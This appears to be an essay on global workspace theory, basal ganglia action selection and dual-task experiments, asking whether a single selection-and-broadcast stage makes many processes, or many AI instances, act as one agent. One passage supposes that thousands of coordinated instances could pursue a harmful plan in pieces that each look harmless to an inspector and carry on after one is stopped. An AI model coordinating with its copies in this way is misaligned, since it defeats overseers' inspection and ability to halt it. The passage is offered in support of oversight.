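# Does a narrow broadcast stage, and not high bandwidth, make many processes act as one agent?

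## The claim that a narrow broadcast stage makes one agent out of many processes

A human brain runs many processes at once, yet a person generally pursues one deliberate action at a time. When someone reaches for a cup at a table, separate groups of neurons detect edges and colours, keep the body upright, follow the conversation and prepare the arm to move. Several cups may be within reach, but the hand goes to one of them and the rest of the body adjusts to that movement.

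In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory to explain how the brain can do so much work in parallel while its stream of thought is so narrow. He proposed that the brain's specialised processes share information through a common stage, which holds very little at any moment and broadcasts its content to all of them. Some people further conclude that this stage, rather than the brain's dense wiring, makes a person act as one agent. If they are right, the same may be true of AI, and whether thousands of running copies of a model act as one agent would depend more on how they select and broadcast a plan than on how much data they exchange.

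### How the workspace operates

The theory starts from a mismatch between how little people can do at once and how much their brains do. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) calls this the theory's central puzzle. People can keep about seven unrelated items in mind, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, which is fewer than a cheap calculator can store. They can follow only one story when a different one is spoken into each ear, and they cannot perform two demanding voluntary actions at the same time. But the cortex alone has 55 billion neurons, on the estimate Baars used, and they form specialised networks that nearly all run together without a command centre.

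Baars answers that the narrow part lets the processes in the vast part exchange information. Specialised processes, each suited to one type of job such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, run in parallel and mostly outside consciousness. Their results compete for entry to the stage, the *global workspace*. Attention favours some results over others, as do goals and expectations, which need not be conscious. The winning content goes to all the other processes at once, which is called the *broadcast*. Each process interprets the content in its own way and uses what it can, and its results may then compete for entry.

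One of Baars's examples is the question "What is 20 x 13?" People are conscious of the question and then, after a short pause in which most notice no work going on, of an answer. According to the theory, the broadcast question reached processes that could handle multiplication, and their result won a place on the stage. The brain did not have to locate those processes in advance. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody can tell beforehand which responders a fire will need.

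Baars and colleagues put the stage's capacity at one to four unrelated items, but concede that this limit still lacks a satisfactory functional explanation. They suggest that global access may impose the limit, since two incompatible broadcasts tend to degrade each other.

### The blackboard programs

Baars took the design from computer science. He recalls in Scientific American's *On Consciousness* that in 1982 he combined the idea of a global workspace architecture with that of the stream of consciousness. His 1988 book, as excerpted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station, and credits AI programs of the 1970s with the idea of a central information exchange. Such a system has no central executive. Different processors take the lead for different jobs and pass control to one another, but they still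 need a common place to communicate.

Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, is the best-known example. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It divided the work among independent programs called knowledge sources. One cut the sound into segments, another proposed syllables, another proposed words, and others assembled phrases. They read from and wrote to a shared database, the blackboard, rather than calling one another directly. Each program ran when its trigger condition was met, so a new syllable on the blackboard would start the program that proposed words.

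Hearsay-II's blackboard held many rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound, each with a credibility rating. In one example, it held "till" and "tell" before "Bob" and "rings" and "brings" after it, which made four candidate phrases. The word program typically proposed about 50 candidates for each syllable position. The bottleneck was a separate component, the scheduler, which gave every waiting action a priority, ran the highest, then recalculated the priorities and repeated. Another program decided when to stop and chose the best-rated phrase, or set of phrases, as the output.

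In Hearsay-II, the blackboard handled sharing and a separate scheduler handled choosing, so an engineer could have replaced the scheduler without changing the blackboard. Baars's theory joins sharing and choosing more closely, because every process receives the content that won the competition for broadcast. People can easily miss this difference when they speak of "a shared workspace", and much of the argument about AI depends on it.

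### The neuronal version

In 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with Michel Kerszberg, proposed how a brain could implement such a stage, which they called the global *neuronal* workspace. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) sets out the hypothesis in full. In this account, the stage consists of neurons with long-distance connections, scattered over many areas but especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, towards the front of the brain. These neurons link systems for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, which otherwise exchange little.

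A content enters the workspace when workspace neurons amplify the processors that represent it and those processors feed activity back, forming a loop that sustains itself long enough for other systems to use the content. One subset of the workspace neurons becomes active while the rest are inhibited, which prevents competing states from being active at the same time. Proponents call the sudden, all-or-none onset *ignition*, and later experiments tried to measure it. Random activity in the workspace neurons produces candidate states, and the surrounding processors, which encode the person's goals, situation and rewards, favour some over others without an inner supervisor.

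The neuronal version allows less on the stage at once than Baars's does. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture from his 2025–26 course at the Collège de France, Dehaene says that only one coalition of processors feeds the workspace at any moment, and that a person can consciously process one mental object while the next has to wait. This *serial bottleneck* applies only to processing that needs the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache expect automatic chains from stimulus to response to run while the workspace is busy, as long as they don't make contradictory demands on the same module. For example, an experienced driver can steer while thinking about dinner.

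The brain's broadcast stage carries few contents at once, but its areas are densely connected. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes the workspace as a core of highly interconnected areas that communicate so extensively and rapidly that information in one soon reaches the others. The paper also calls this core a "structural bottleneck", because it routes information between the other processors. Dehaene reports from tracer studies in macaques that 66 percent of all pairs of cortical areas are connected, compared with 92 percent of pairs within the core. A contrast between a narrow stage and dense wiring therefore has to refer to dense wiring among the specialised processes.

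### From conscious access to a single plan

Baars and the neuronal theorists set out to explain *conscious access*, or why some information in the brain becomes available for report, reasoning and flexible control while most does not. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still describe the theory that way in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Their commentary is about the "J-space", a set of internal patterns in a language model that researchers at Anthropic found to act like a workspace. Using the theory to explain why a person has one plan at a time extends it beyond conscious access.

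The original texts offer some support for the extension. Dehaene and Naccache argued in 2001, more tentatively than elsewhere in the paper, that people need consciousness to start intentional behaviour. Their evidence includes patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter makes them guess, some of these patients point very accurately to objects there, but they never begin a visually guided action towards that region on their own. Information that doesn't reach the workspace can evidently guide a movement, but on this account it cannot start an intentional action.

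This claim is still weaker than the claim that the workspace makes all of a person's actions fit together. Baars lists decision-making as one of nine functions of consciousness, but he adds that "the theatre is not an executive". The theatre is his metaphor for the workspace and its audience of unconscious processes. In his view, systems in the frontal cortex probably exercise control by using the broadcast, much as a government tries to control the news.

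The full claim needs five premises:

1. The work of a brain goes on in many specialised processes that run in parallel.
2. The brain also has a stage that handles one content, or very few, at a time and broadcasts it to those processes.
3. This stage produces unity of action. A person pursues one plan at a time because one plan at a time wins the stage and binds the other processes.
4. Dense connectivity, meaning direct links between most or all pairs of processes, does not produce unity of action, and neither does a high rate of exchange. Without a stage that selects, well-connected processes could go on pursuing several plans.
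5. The same holds for many instances of an AI model. They act as one agent if they select and broadcast one plan, even if they exchange little else, and they do not if they lack such a procedure, however much they exchange.

Premises 1 and 2 are part of global workspace theory. Baars and Franklin (2003) include specialised networks and a fleeting, widely broadcast memory among its minimal assumptions. The other three premises go further, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the rest. For example, someone could accept premise 3, that a narrow stage unifies action in the brain, but reject premise 4 because they think a rich enough exchange would unify it as well. Premise 5 also requires that the unity comes from how a brain organises its processes, rather than from something AI instances lack, such as a single body with one pair of hands.

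### Bandwidth, topology and the selection rule

People often say that a system acts as one agent because its parts are well "integrated". That word covers at least three properties, and the claim about a narrow broadcast stage makes a different prediction about each.

*Bandwidth* is how much information the parts can pass to one another per unit of time. *Topology* is the pattern of which parts can send information to which others. The *selection rule* is the procedure that picks one of several competing contents or plans, which then binds the rest of the system. A system's *architecture* consists of its topology, its selection rule, and the rules for who may write to the shared stage.

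Suppose three AI instances are fixing the same bug, and each proposes a different fix. A faster connection that lets them send whole files instead of short messages would raise the bandwidth, and a shared notice board in place of private messages would change the topology, but neither determines which fix goes into the program. For that they need a rule, such as taking a vote, accepting the first proposal on the board, or leaving the decision to an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results.

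A shared stage and a selection rule can each exist without the other. If everyone posts plans on the board and nobody chooses among them, they have a shared stage but no selection rule. If the three instances are numbered, have all heard every plan, and follow the convention that the lowest-numbered instance's plan counts, they have a selection rule but no central place where the choice happens. Global workspace theory combines the two, and premise 3 follows it in doing so.

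Linking every pair of *n* processes directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, whereas linking each process to a shared stage takes only *n*. For 1,000 processes, that is 499,500 links against 1,000. The number of links does not determine the bandwidth, because 499,500 links that each carry one number a minute could together carry less data than a single shared stage. In practice, however, adding links usually adds bandwidth, so an experiment that compares a sparse system with a fully connected one may change both at once. Such an experiment bears on premise 4 only to the extent that it separates their effects.

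### What kind of unity

*Unity of action* means that the parts of a system carry out one plan at a time, made up of compatible actions. The plan can include several actions at once, such as walking and talking. A person whose left hand buttons a shirt while the right hand unbuttons it lacks unity of action.

Having the same goals is different from acting as one agent. Two climbers who both want to reach the summit may set off up different ridges, each counting on the other to bring the rope. Two removal workers whose only common interest is getting paid can carry a piano up a staircase because one of them calls the steps on the way up.

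Finally, unified *experience* concerns whether a single subject has all the experiences. Mashour and colleagues separate access consciousness, the availability of information to many processes, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, and note that the importance of this distinction is still hotly debated. Other theories of consciousness have different starting points. Integrated information theory, for example, ties it to a highly integrated structure of causes and effects. The claim about agents can leave that dispute open, because a thousand programs could carry out one plan without any experience.

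### Many instances of one model

A language model is a large collection of numbers called *weights*, which are adjusted during training and usually stay fixed while people use the model. An *instance* is one running copy of the model with its own *context*, the text and other data it is working from. As an instance processes its context, it computes temporary internal values called *activations* and uses them to produce the next piece of output. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once.

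All of these share the weights, including whatever knowledge, habits and goals training has put there, but they do not share contexts or activations. If one instance reads a document, the others learn nothing of it unless a person or program passes the information on. This is usually done in written text, though in *latent communication* agents pass each other internal activations instead. Even two instances with identical contexts can diverge, because models commonly pick each next word with some randomness, and their contexts differ once they pick different words.

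Instances of one model are thus more alike than any two people in what they bring to a task, but they share no more of what they currently know and are doing than strangers do. They may well have shared goals from the start, but shared goals alone do not make them act as one agent, just as they did not for the climbers.

The difference matters for safety. Thousands of instances that act as one agent could pursue a harmful plan in pieces that each look harmless to an inspector, and stopping one instance might do little if the others can take over its part. Thousands that act separately could work against each other or repeat the same mistake in many places, but a developer might have a better chance of using some of them to check the rest. If premises 3 to 5 are true, an overseer should watch the place where the instances settle on a plan, and should not assume that a low volume of messages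 is safe, since a plan can fit in a sentence. If premise 4 is false, watching that place would not be enough, because a sufficiently rich exchange could make the instances act as one agent without it.

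## Theoretical arguments for and against a single selection stage

The idea that a narrow stage produces unity of action draws on the fact that a body cannot make two incompatible movements at once. If several processes each generate a possible movement and only one can happen, something has to determine which. Most of the arguments below show that a brain needs some form of selection. Showing that selection needs a single stage is harder, and showing that this stage must also broadcast what it selects is harder still.

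### One body and many possible movements

The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, imagines a player with a football and a basketball in view. Two balls and two legs make four possible kicks, but the player can make only one at a time. Even if the player's brain could process everything it needed for all four kicks at once, the player would still have to choose one. The need to select therefore doesn't depend on a shortage of processing power.

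Most psychologists since the 1950s have followed Donald Broadbent in assuming that attention manages the brain's limited capacity to process information. But in the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and his collaborators found that trained people could do two attention-demanding tasks together without much interference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on attention. Neisser concluded that any bottleneck people do have must often lie in coordinating behaviour. For example, one hand can't write and throw a ball at the same time, however much information the brain can process.

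In 1987 the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann developed a similar idea, which they called *selection for action*. *Grasping a fruit* (Castiello, 1996) illustrates it with a person choosing a piece of fruit from a bowl. Many fruits are visible and within reach, and any of them could guide the hand. On Allport's account, the brain has to keep what it knows about the other fruits from controlling the reach. Allport and Neumann also applied the idea to thinking that involves no movement. Someone solving a puzzle in their head still has to use some of the available information and ignore the rest.

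A competition spread across many places can produce a single winner, however many competitors enter it, provided that they affect one another. If they don't, it may produce two. *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* describes the oldest model of this kind, in which evidence for each action builds up separately until it reaches a threshold, so two actions can cross their thresholds together. Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997), in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, proposed that objects compete in many sensory and motor brain systems at once, and that these competitions are linked so that the systems converge on the same object. If so, the brain would have one target for action without a single selection stage.

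### Routine and deliberate control

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) divides the work of choosing actions between two mechanisms. The lower one, *contention scheduling*, handles familiar behaviour. Each well-learned action has a *schema*, a stored programme that the surroundings can trigger, and conflicting schemas inhibit one another until one wins. The upper one, the *supervisory attentional system*, is engaged when an action is new, poorly learned, dangerous or critical, or when it needs planning. It biases the competition among schemas, but contention scheduling still resolves it.

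Suppose someone is driving to a friend's house along the road they usually take to work. At the junction where the routes split, the familiar turn has the stronger schema, so the supervisory system has to add weight to the other turn. If the driver is thinking about something else, they may end up at the office. Cooper and Shallice, in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, built a computer model of the lower mechanism, in which actions compete within a hierarchical network. They wanted it to explain both small lapses in healthy people and the severe breakdown of routine action after some kinds of brain damage.

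If Norman and Shallice are right, people carry out routine actions one at a time without help from the upper system. The global workspace looks more like that upper system, since both deal with novel situations and planning. It would then help produce one plan by influencing a competition elsewhere, which is a smaller role than it has in premise 3.

### The basal ganglia as a central selector

The best-developed case for a central selector concerns the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that all vertebrates have. In *The Basal Ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argued that the core function of these structures is to resolve conflicts between systems that need the same limited resource, such as a set of muscles.

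They compared several ways to build a selector. Robot designers had used a fixed order of priority, in which higher layers of control override lower ones, but engineers find it difficult to set the right order in advance as a robot gets more complex. In another design, which has no central part, every competitor inhibits every other. A competitor with a small lead weakens its rivals, which then inhibit it less, so its lead grows until it wins outright. In a central design, each competitor sends a signal to a shared selector and receives one back.

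Redgrave and colleagues favour the central design partly because it needs fewer links. If each of *n* competitors inhibits all the others, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1) links, whereas a central selector needs 2*n*. For 10 competitors that is 90 links against 20, and for 100 it is 9,900 against 200. Adding an eleventh competitor to a group of ten takes 20 new links without a central selector and two with one. The designs tie at six links each when there are only three competitors, so the saving matters for large systems. Evolution, or an engineer, can also change a separate selector without disturbing the parts that perceive and move.

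This argument is about efficiency, and the design without a centre also picks one winner. That design is therefore a counterexample to the strongest reading of premise 4, since a densely connected network achieves unity of action with no shared stage. It does so because its links are inhibitory. If they carried only information or excitation, several competitors could stay active together, so what the links do matters at least as much as how many there are. Mutual inhibition is still a selection rule, but it operates throughout the network at once.

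### How the selector picks a winner

Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, look back at the mathematical model that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published in 2001. In that model, the basal ganglia work like a set of brakes, one for each action, that are on by default. Neurons in the output structures fire constantly, around 60 times a second in primates, and each spike inhibits the neurons they target. To select an action, the basal ganglia silence the part of the output that holds that action back.

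Selection begins when each system that can command an action sends the basal ganglia a signal. The signal's strength reflects the action's *salience*, or how strongly the situation and the animal's needs support it. Nearby food and low energy reserves, for example, both raise the salience of feeding. The signals must all use the same scale so that the basal ganglia can compare a need for water with a threat.

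Each bid inhibits the output for its own action through a structure called the striatum, which loosens the brake on that action. It also excites the output for every action through the subthalamic nucleus, which tightens all the brakes. An action is released only if the inhibition of its output outweighs the shared excitation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. The strength of the brake on each action is a resting value of 1, plus the shared excitation (half the sum of all the bids), minus the action's own bid. An action goes ahead when its brake reaches 0. At first the bids for feeding, drinking and escape are 6, 3 and 1, so the shared excitation is 5. Then a shadow passes overhead, the bid for escape jumps to 11, and the shared excitation rises to 10.

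| Action | Bid before | Brake before | Bid after | Brake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Drinking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Escape | 1 | 5 | 11 | 0 |

The animal stops feeding and runs, though it is as hungry as before and the escape system has no direct link to the feeding system. The escape system's bid lifts the inhibition on escape and raises the total of all bids, which restores the inhibition on feeding.

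The toy version fails when more competitors join. If grooming had entered at the start with a bid of 2, the shared excitation would have risen to 6, the brake on feeding would have been 1, and the animal would have done nothing. In the full model, the subthalamic nucleus excites a neighbouring structure, the globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return. This feedback loop makes the shared excitation grow more slowly than the number of bids. Humphries and Gurney report that this keeps the selector working however many competitors join.

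*A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* describes a simulation that researchers fitted only to biological constraints, such as the strength of connections. They did not assume that the circuit selects actions, but the simulation could still select them. This is some evidence for the selection account because it suggests that the circuit is suited to selection, though it can't show that the living brain uses the circuit only for selection.

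This selector receives bids and releases one action. It broadcasts no content, so the losing systems don't receive the winner's plan. But its choices can affect what information other parts of the brain exchange. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* describes a simulation in which the chosen action also controls which cortical regions can pass information to one another. Selection governs information exchange in this simulation, which matches the order of importance that premises 3 and 4 suggest, but the simulation has no global workspace.

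Redgrave and colleagues do not claim that the basal ganglia do all the selecting. People can walk and chew gum at the same time, so each set of muscles needs its own competition between actions. But separate competitions could produce a bad combination, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. They therefore propose a hierarchy in which the highest level selects a general course of action, the middle level selects actions that serve it, and the lowest level selects patterns of muscle activity. Several selectors can serve one plan if a higher choice limits the options of the lower ones.

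### Why doing one thing at a time can be the better design

Another argument for serial control would apply even to a system with no body and plenty of processing power. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on attention describes it in terms of "capacity excess". People can be distracted by stimuli irrelevant to their current task because they have the capacity to process them. On this view, selection keeps the extra processing from interfering with the task.

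Interference is most likely where tasks share parts. Suppose a person sees the word "red" in green ink. Reading the word and naming the ink both use the systems that prepare speech. If both tasks run together, those systems receive "red" and "green" at once, and the output may be late or wrong. A designer could give each task its own speech system, but would then have to build and train two, and improving one would not improve the other. Alternatively, the tasks could share one system and take turns. This serial control allows only one task at a time, but it lets both tasks use what the system has learned, so it can be worthwhile even if hardware is cheap.

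The argument explains why some tasks would queue, but not why there would be only one queue. Two tasks with no parts in common need not wait for each other, which may be why Neisser's trained subjects could combine theirs. To conclude that the whole system has a single stage, one must also assume that most demanding tasks share some part and that this part is the workspace. Defenders of the workspace can reply that broadcasting is itself such a part, since all the processes share it. That would explain why incompatible broadcasts degrade each other, as Baars and colleagues suggest they do. This reply explains why a broadcast stage should be narrow once a brain has one. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's delays on paired tasks come from one queue or several.

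### Integrated information theory and the narrow hub

On a rival view, a system is one thing to the extent that its parts affect one another, and a narrow hub is a sign of disunity. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives this idea a mathematical form. It measures the effect that a system's parts have on the system itself.

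If two switches each copy the other's last position, anyone who knows both current positions can predict both positions at the next step. The prediction fails if noise replaces the links, so the theory counts the two switches as one system. It counts four switches arranged in two such pairs as two systems, because cutting between the pairs does not affect these predictions.

In the theory, the *integrated information* of any larger system is what is lost at the cut that makes the least difference to the whole. Among overlapping candidate sets of parts, the theory uses the one with the highest value. The structure of causes and effects within that set determines a quantity called Φ (phi), which the theory equates with the amount of consciousness.

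A system joined by a narrow hub would tend to score low. Suppose a hundred specialised processes affect one another only through a hub that carries very little information. Cutting the system at the hub would then make little difference, so the whole would have a low value even if the hub coordinated the processes perfectly. The theory might count the processes as separate systems. A densely connected core, like the one Mashour and colleagues describe in the brain, could have a high value of its own without including the specialised processes.

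In 2024 Tononi and colleagues compared a small network of logic units with a basic computer that simulated it exactly, giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Under integrated information theory, however, the computer divided into many small systems with negligible Φ. They attributed this to the computer's architecture, which forces the simulated units through the same few physical components.

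Defenders of the claim about agents can accept this result. If two systems behave identically but differ in Φ, then Φ does not determine whether a system carries out one plan at a time. Φ would also be hard to use as a test, because nobody can calculate it exactly for large systems and the approximations can disagree even for very small ones. Anyone who thinks rich exchange makes many processes act as one needs a different argument, for example that processes with enough information about one another will converge on compatible plans by themselves.

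### Skilled movement outside the workspace

A standing person who tips back very slightly tightens the ankles to stay upright. In *Research snap-shot*, an online discussion of the workspace and motor control, one participant argues that this correction does not pass through the workspace and may not even reach the cortex. The participant contrasts it with Ian Waterman, who had to think about his movements to connect them to feedback, and who collapsed if he was distracted. Most people evidently coordinate their balance without conscious attention, and managing balance would be a poor use of a stage that holds one item at a time.

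Animal studies provide stronger evidence. Redgrave and colleagues report that rats still feed, groom, orient and defend themselves in basic ways after surgeons remove most of the forebrain, which includes the cortex. Damage to the relevant areas of the basal ganglia seriously impairs the same behaviours. An animal can therefore act in an organised way without most of the tissue where the neuronal theorists locate the workspace.

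Newman and Baars (1993) had already included a division of labour in the theory. In their account, the workspace is slow and prone to error, and the brain needs it for problems that are new or too complex for its existing methods. On this reply, balance and habit should not need the workspace.

Others defend a broader role for selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether action requires attention. Sebastian Watzl argues that people can perform purely habitual actions without it. Wu answers that attention is present even when people can't notice it by introspection, and that the link between a stimulus and a response may have been set beforehand. Participants in *Research snap-shot* suggest a compromise, in which the basal ganglia select an action and the workspace strengthens some of the bids. For example, a thought about the dentist could then get someone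 off the sofa without the workspace directly controlling any muscles.

The division of labour answers the objection but narrows premise 3. The workspace may explain why a person follows one *deliberate* plan at a time, while much of the coordination between a person's movements comes from reflexes, learned skills and selection mechanisms outside the workspace. Wu replies that habits still involve selection, but the selection he describes need not be conscious, so his reply gives no reason to think that habits use the workspace.

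### Whether the bottleneck is a cause or a result

The one-body argument can also count against the claim that a narrow stage produces unity. People may do one thing at a time because they have one body, and evolution may have produced a narrow stage because the brain has to control that body. The stage would then be a result of this unity rather than its cause. A system without a body might not need such a stage, and adding one might not make it an agent.

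Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, gives this worry some support, although he endorses global workspace theory. He argued that a workspace is not enough to make a conscious subject. An animal's body stays in one piece and carries its senses with it, so its brain processes share a point of view and can all interpret a message about "this cat". They also share the purpose of keeping that body well. In Shanahan's account, the unity of what appears in the workspace follows from the unity of the body.

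Shanahan's example of a workspace without a body is a village with a local radio station. Residents phone in news of jumble sales and car accidents, the station picks what to broadcast, and everyone hears it. The village has parallel specialists, competition and broadcast, yet few people would call it one agent. Shanahan adds that the idea of a winner makes sense only if the competitors share a criterion for success. A body supplies such a criterion, but the residents may want quite different things from the news and need not share one.

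One good reply from defenders of a single selection stage draws on Allport and Neumann's point about mental action. If people also have to select when they solve puzzles in their heads, then limits on the limbs can't fully explain selection. This reply is incomplete, because a brain that evolved to control one body might use the same habits of control in thought.

The other reply is that a selection stage can result from having one body and still be a cause of unified action. Similarly, a town puts up traffic lights because two roads cross, and cars still collide when the lights fail. Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments that in effect disabled selection. When researchers used drugs to keep part of the output of a rat's basal ganglia permanently released, the rat could not resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and, if possible, biting it. It still had one body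 and coordinated its head and mouth well, but it had lost the ability to hold an action back. Having one body therefore limits which movements can happen together but doesn't determine which one happens.

This second reply gives strong support to the claim that selection has a causal role. It gives less support to the workspace, because the experiments interfered with the basal ganglia and the structures they control. It also does not refute Shanahan's point about purpose. A selector needs a standard for comparing bids, and an animal's bodily needs provide much of that standard. A system without a body would have to get its standard elsewhere, such as from its training or instructions. Cases in which two streams of control share one body, as seems to happen in some split-brain patients, help to separate the two explanations.

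### One plan at a time and consistent plans over time

A stage that holds only one plan at a time can still switch plans from one moment to the next. Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal has food on one side of a field and water on the other. It takes a few bites, its hunger falls just below its thirst, and it sets off for the water. After a few sips, its thirst falls below its hunger, and it turns back. The animal pursues one course of action at every moment, but it spends most of the day walking between the food and the water instead of eating or drinking.

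Redgrave and colleagues call this *dithering*, and their selector counters it with feedback. Once an action wins, the feedback strengthens its bid and weakens the others, so a rival needs more than a tiny lead to take over. Too much feedback would keep an animal eating when a predator arrives. Feedback also does not always prevent dithering, and *Research snap-shot* describes a robot with a selector of this kind that, when faced with two strong and conflicting bids, did a bit of one response and then a bit of the other without committing to either.

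Feedback of this sort helps with switching from one moment to the next, but it doesn't keep plans consistent from day to day. Someone might book a Friday flight on Monday, then agree on Tuesday to host a dinner that Friday. They made one decision at a time, and each choice may have won a fair competition. To avoid the clash, they need to remember the flight when deciding about the dinner, and they need goals stable enough that the trip still matters to them on Tuesday.

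Defenders can answer that the workspace was meant to work with other systems, including long-term memory, which also receives its broadcasts. A thought about dinner on Friday could therefore call up the memory of the flight. Wu similarly thinks that intentions must constrain selection for the result to count as intentional action. In the hierarchy that Redgrave and colleagues propose, a lasting choice at the top also restricts many short competitions below.

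These answers show how a serial stage could help a system act consistently over time, but they rely on memory and goals that the stage doesn't supply. Two systems with identical stages could therefore differ in whether they keep to a plan. A person usually already has one memory and one set of needs. Many processes that share a stage but keep separate memories may agree on a plan today but forget it, or no longer want it, tomorrow.

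## Laboratory measurements of the serial limit in people

In the laboratory, even pressing a key and saying a word interfere with each other when people have to respond to two different signals that come close together. People rarely notice such a limit in daily life, because they can talk while they drive and read magazines on exercise bicycles. Psychologists have used this interference to work out which parts of a task can run alongside another task and which have to wait. Their results are the main evidence for premise 2's claim that the brain has a stage that handles one content, or very few, at a time.

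### The psychological refractory period

Suppose someone has to press a key when a light comes on and say a word when a tone sounds. Each task takes 400 milliseconds (ms) by itself: 100 to perceive the signal, 200 to decide on the response and 100 to make it. The tone sounds 50 ms after the light. If the person can perceive and move in parallel but can make only one decision at a time, the two tasks unfold like this, counting from the moment the light comes on:

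| Stage | Light task | Tone task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0–100 ms | 50–150 ms |
| Waiting | none | 150–300 ms |
| Decision | 100–300 ms | 300–500 ms |
| Movement | 300–400 ms | 500–600 ms |

The keypress comes on time, but the spoken word comes 550 ms after the tone instead of 400, because the second decision has to wait 150 ms for the first to finish. If the tone comes 10 ms sooner, the wait grows by 10 ms. If it comes 200 ms or more after the light, there is no wait. The second response therefore takes 400 + (200 − *g*) ms when the gap *g* between the light and the tone is less than 200 ms, and 400 ms otherwise.

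Measured delays follow this pattern fairly closely. As the gap between the signals shrinks, the first response often hardly changes, while the second slows by up to one millisecond for each millisecond the gap shortens. C. W. Telford reported the effect in 1931 and named it the *psychological refractory period*, by analogy with the short time after a neuron fires when ordinary stimulation won't make it fire again. Pashler (1994) reviewed six decades of experiments on the effect in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*. Researchers had found the delay when people answered with a hand and a foot, a hand and the voice, or a hand and the eyes, and when they heard one signal and saw the other.

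Surprise doesn't explain the delay in tasks where people choose between responses. The delay persists when the experimenter keeps the gap the same for a whole block of trials, so that people know exactly when the second signal will come. It nearly disappears when the first signal appears but people don't have to respond to it.

### The stage that has to wait

The delay alone doesn't reveal which stage causes it. If people could make two decisions at once but only one movement at a time, the second response would still come late. Pashler's *central-bottleneck model* puts the limit at the decision, between perception and movement. To test it, experimenters lengthen one stage of one task and see which responses slow down. In the example above, adding 100 ms to a single stage would have these effects:

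| Stage made 100 ms longer | First response takes | Second response takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 ms | 550 ms |
| First decision | 500 ms | 650 ms |
| First movement | 500 ms | 550 ms |
| Second perception | 400 ms | 550 ms |
| Second decision | 400 ms | 650 ms |

These are the model's four main predictions, and Pashler explains them with the example of a bank with one teller. If a customer takes longer at the window, the next customer has to wait longer, but stepping aside to count the money delays no one else. The next customer can fill in a deposit slip slowly while waiting without losing any time. If that customer then spends three extra minutes at the window, they always finish three minutes later.

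The prediction about slow perception is the most distinctive. In the table, the extra 100 ms does not delay the second response because it falls within the wait. With a gap of 500 ms there would be no wait, and the second response would be 100 ms late. In several experiments, making the second signal fainter delayed the response less at short gaps than at long ones, as the model predicts. McCann and Johnston instead made the second decision harder by shuffling which key went with which shape. This slowed the second response by about 60 ms at every gap. If only movements had to queue, some of the extra decision time would also have fallen within the wait at short gaps.

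To test what happens after the first decision, Pashler and Christian had people answer the first signal with either one keypress or a sequence of three. The sequence took about 489 ms longer to finish, but the spoken answer to the second signal came only 64 ms later. Pashler suggests that this small delay arose because people sometimes had to correct a sequence, which would have occupied the bottleneck again.

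Recalling the second word of a memorised pair has to wait in the same queue as choosing a movement, and so does mentally rotating a letter to judge whether it is a mirror image. But people can look for a green T among green Os and red Ts while choosing a response to a tone, and they find it almost as accurately as when they do the tasks separately. They can evidently recognise familiar objects without the central stage, though they often need it for unfamiliar operations on what they see.

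These findings partly settle whether there is one queue or several. At least one queue is general, because a spoken answer to a tone delays a keypress for a light even though the two tasks share no sense or limb. Others are more specific. For example, people who have started a sequence of keypresses with one hand usually finish it before they press a key with the other.

The bottleneck doesn't have to be in one place, however. Pashler notes that it could be one mechanism spread widely through the brain, or separate mechanisms that inhibit each other so that only one can work at a time. The second possibility resembles the selector without a centre that Redgrave and colleagues considered, and response times can't easily distinguish it from a shared stage. They also don't show whether the brain broadcasts a decision after making it. The refractory period therefore supports the "one at a time"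 part of premise 2 much better than the rest.

*The Brain's Router* describes a network model of serial processing that explains the limit in a way closer to workspace theory. People can follow an arbitrary instruction, such as using the right hand for a red square, by linking processors that don't normally work together. On this account, setting up these links is slow, at 100 to 500 ms per step, and ties up resources that other tasks need.

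### The attentional blink

People can also miss a second signal completely. In a typical experiment, letters flash one after another in the same place, around ten a second, and the person has to report two of them. People often miss the second target if it appears within 500 ms of the first (Jacoby, Visser and colleagues, 2011, *No Evidence for Early Modulation of Evoked Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*). Psychologists call this the *attentional blink*.

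One stage could cause both effects. In a refractory-period experiment, the brain can usually hold the second signal until the stage is free. In a rapid stream, the next letter soon overwrites the target, so the target may be lost before the stage is free.

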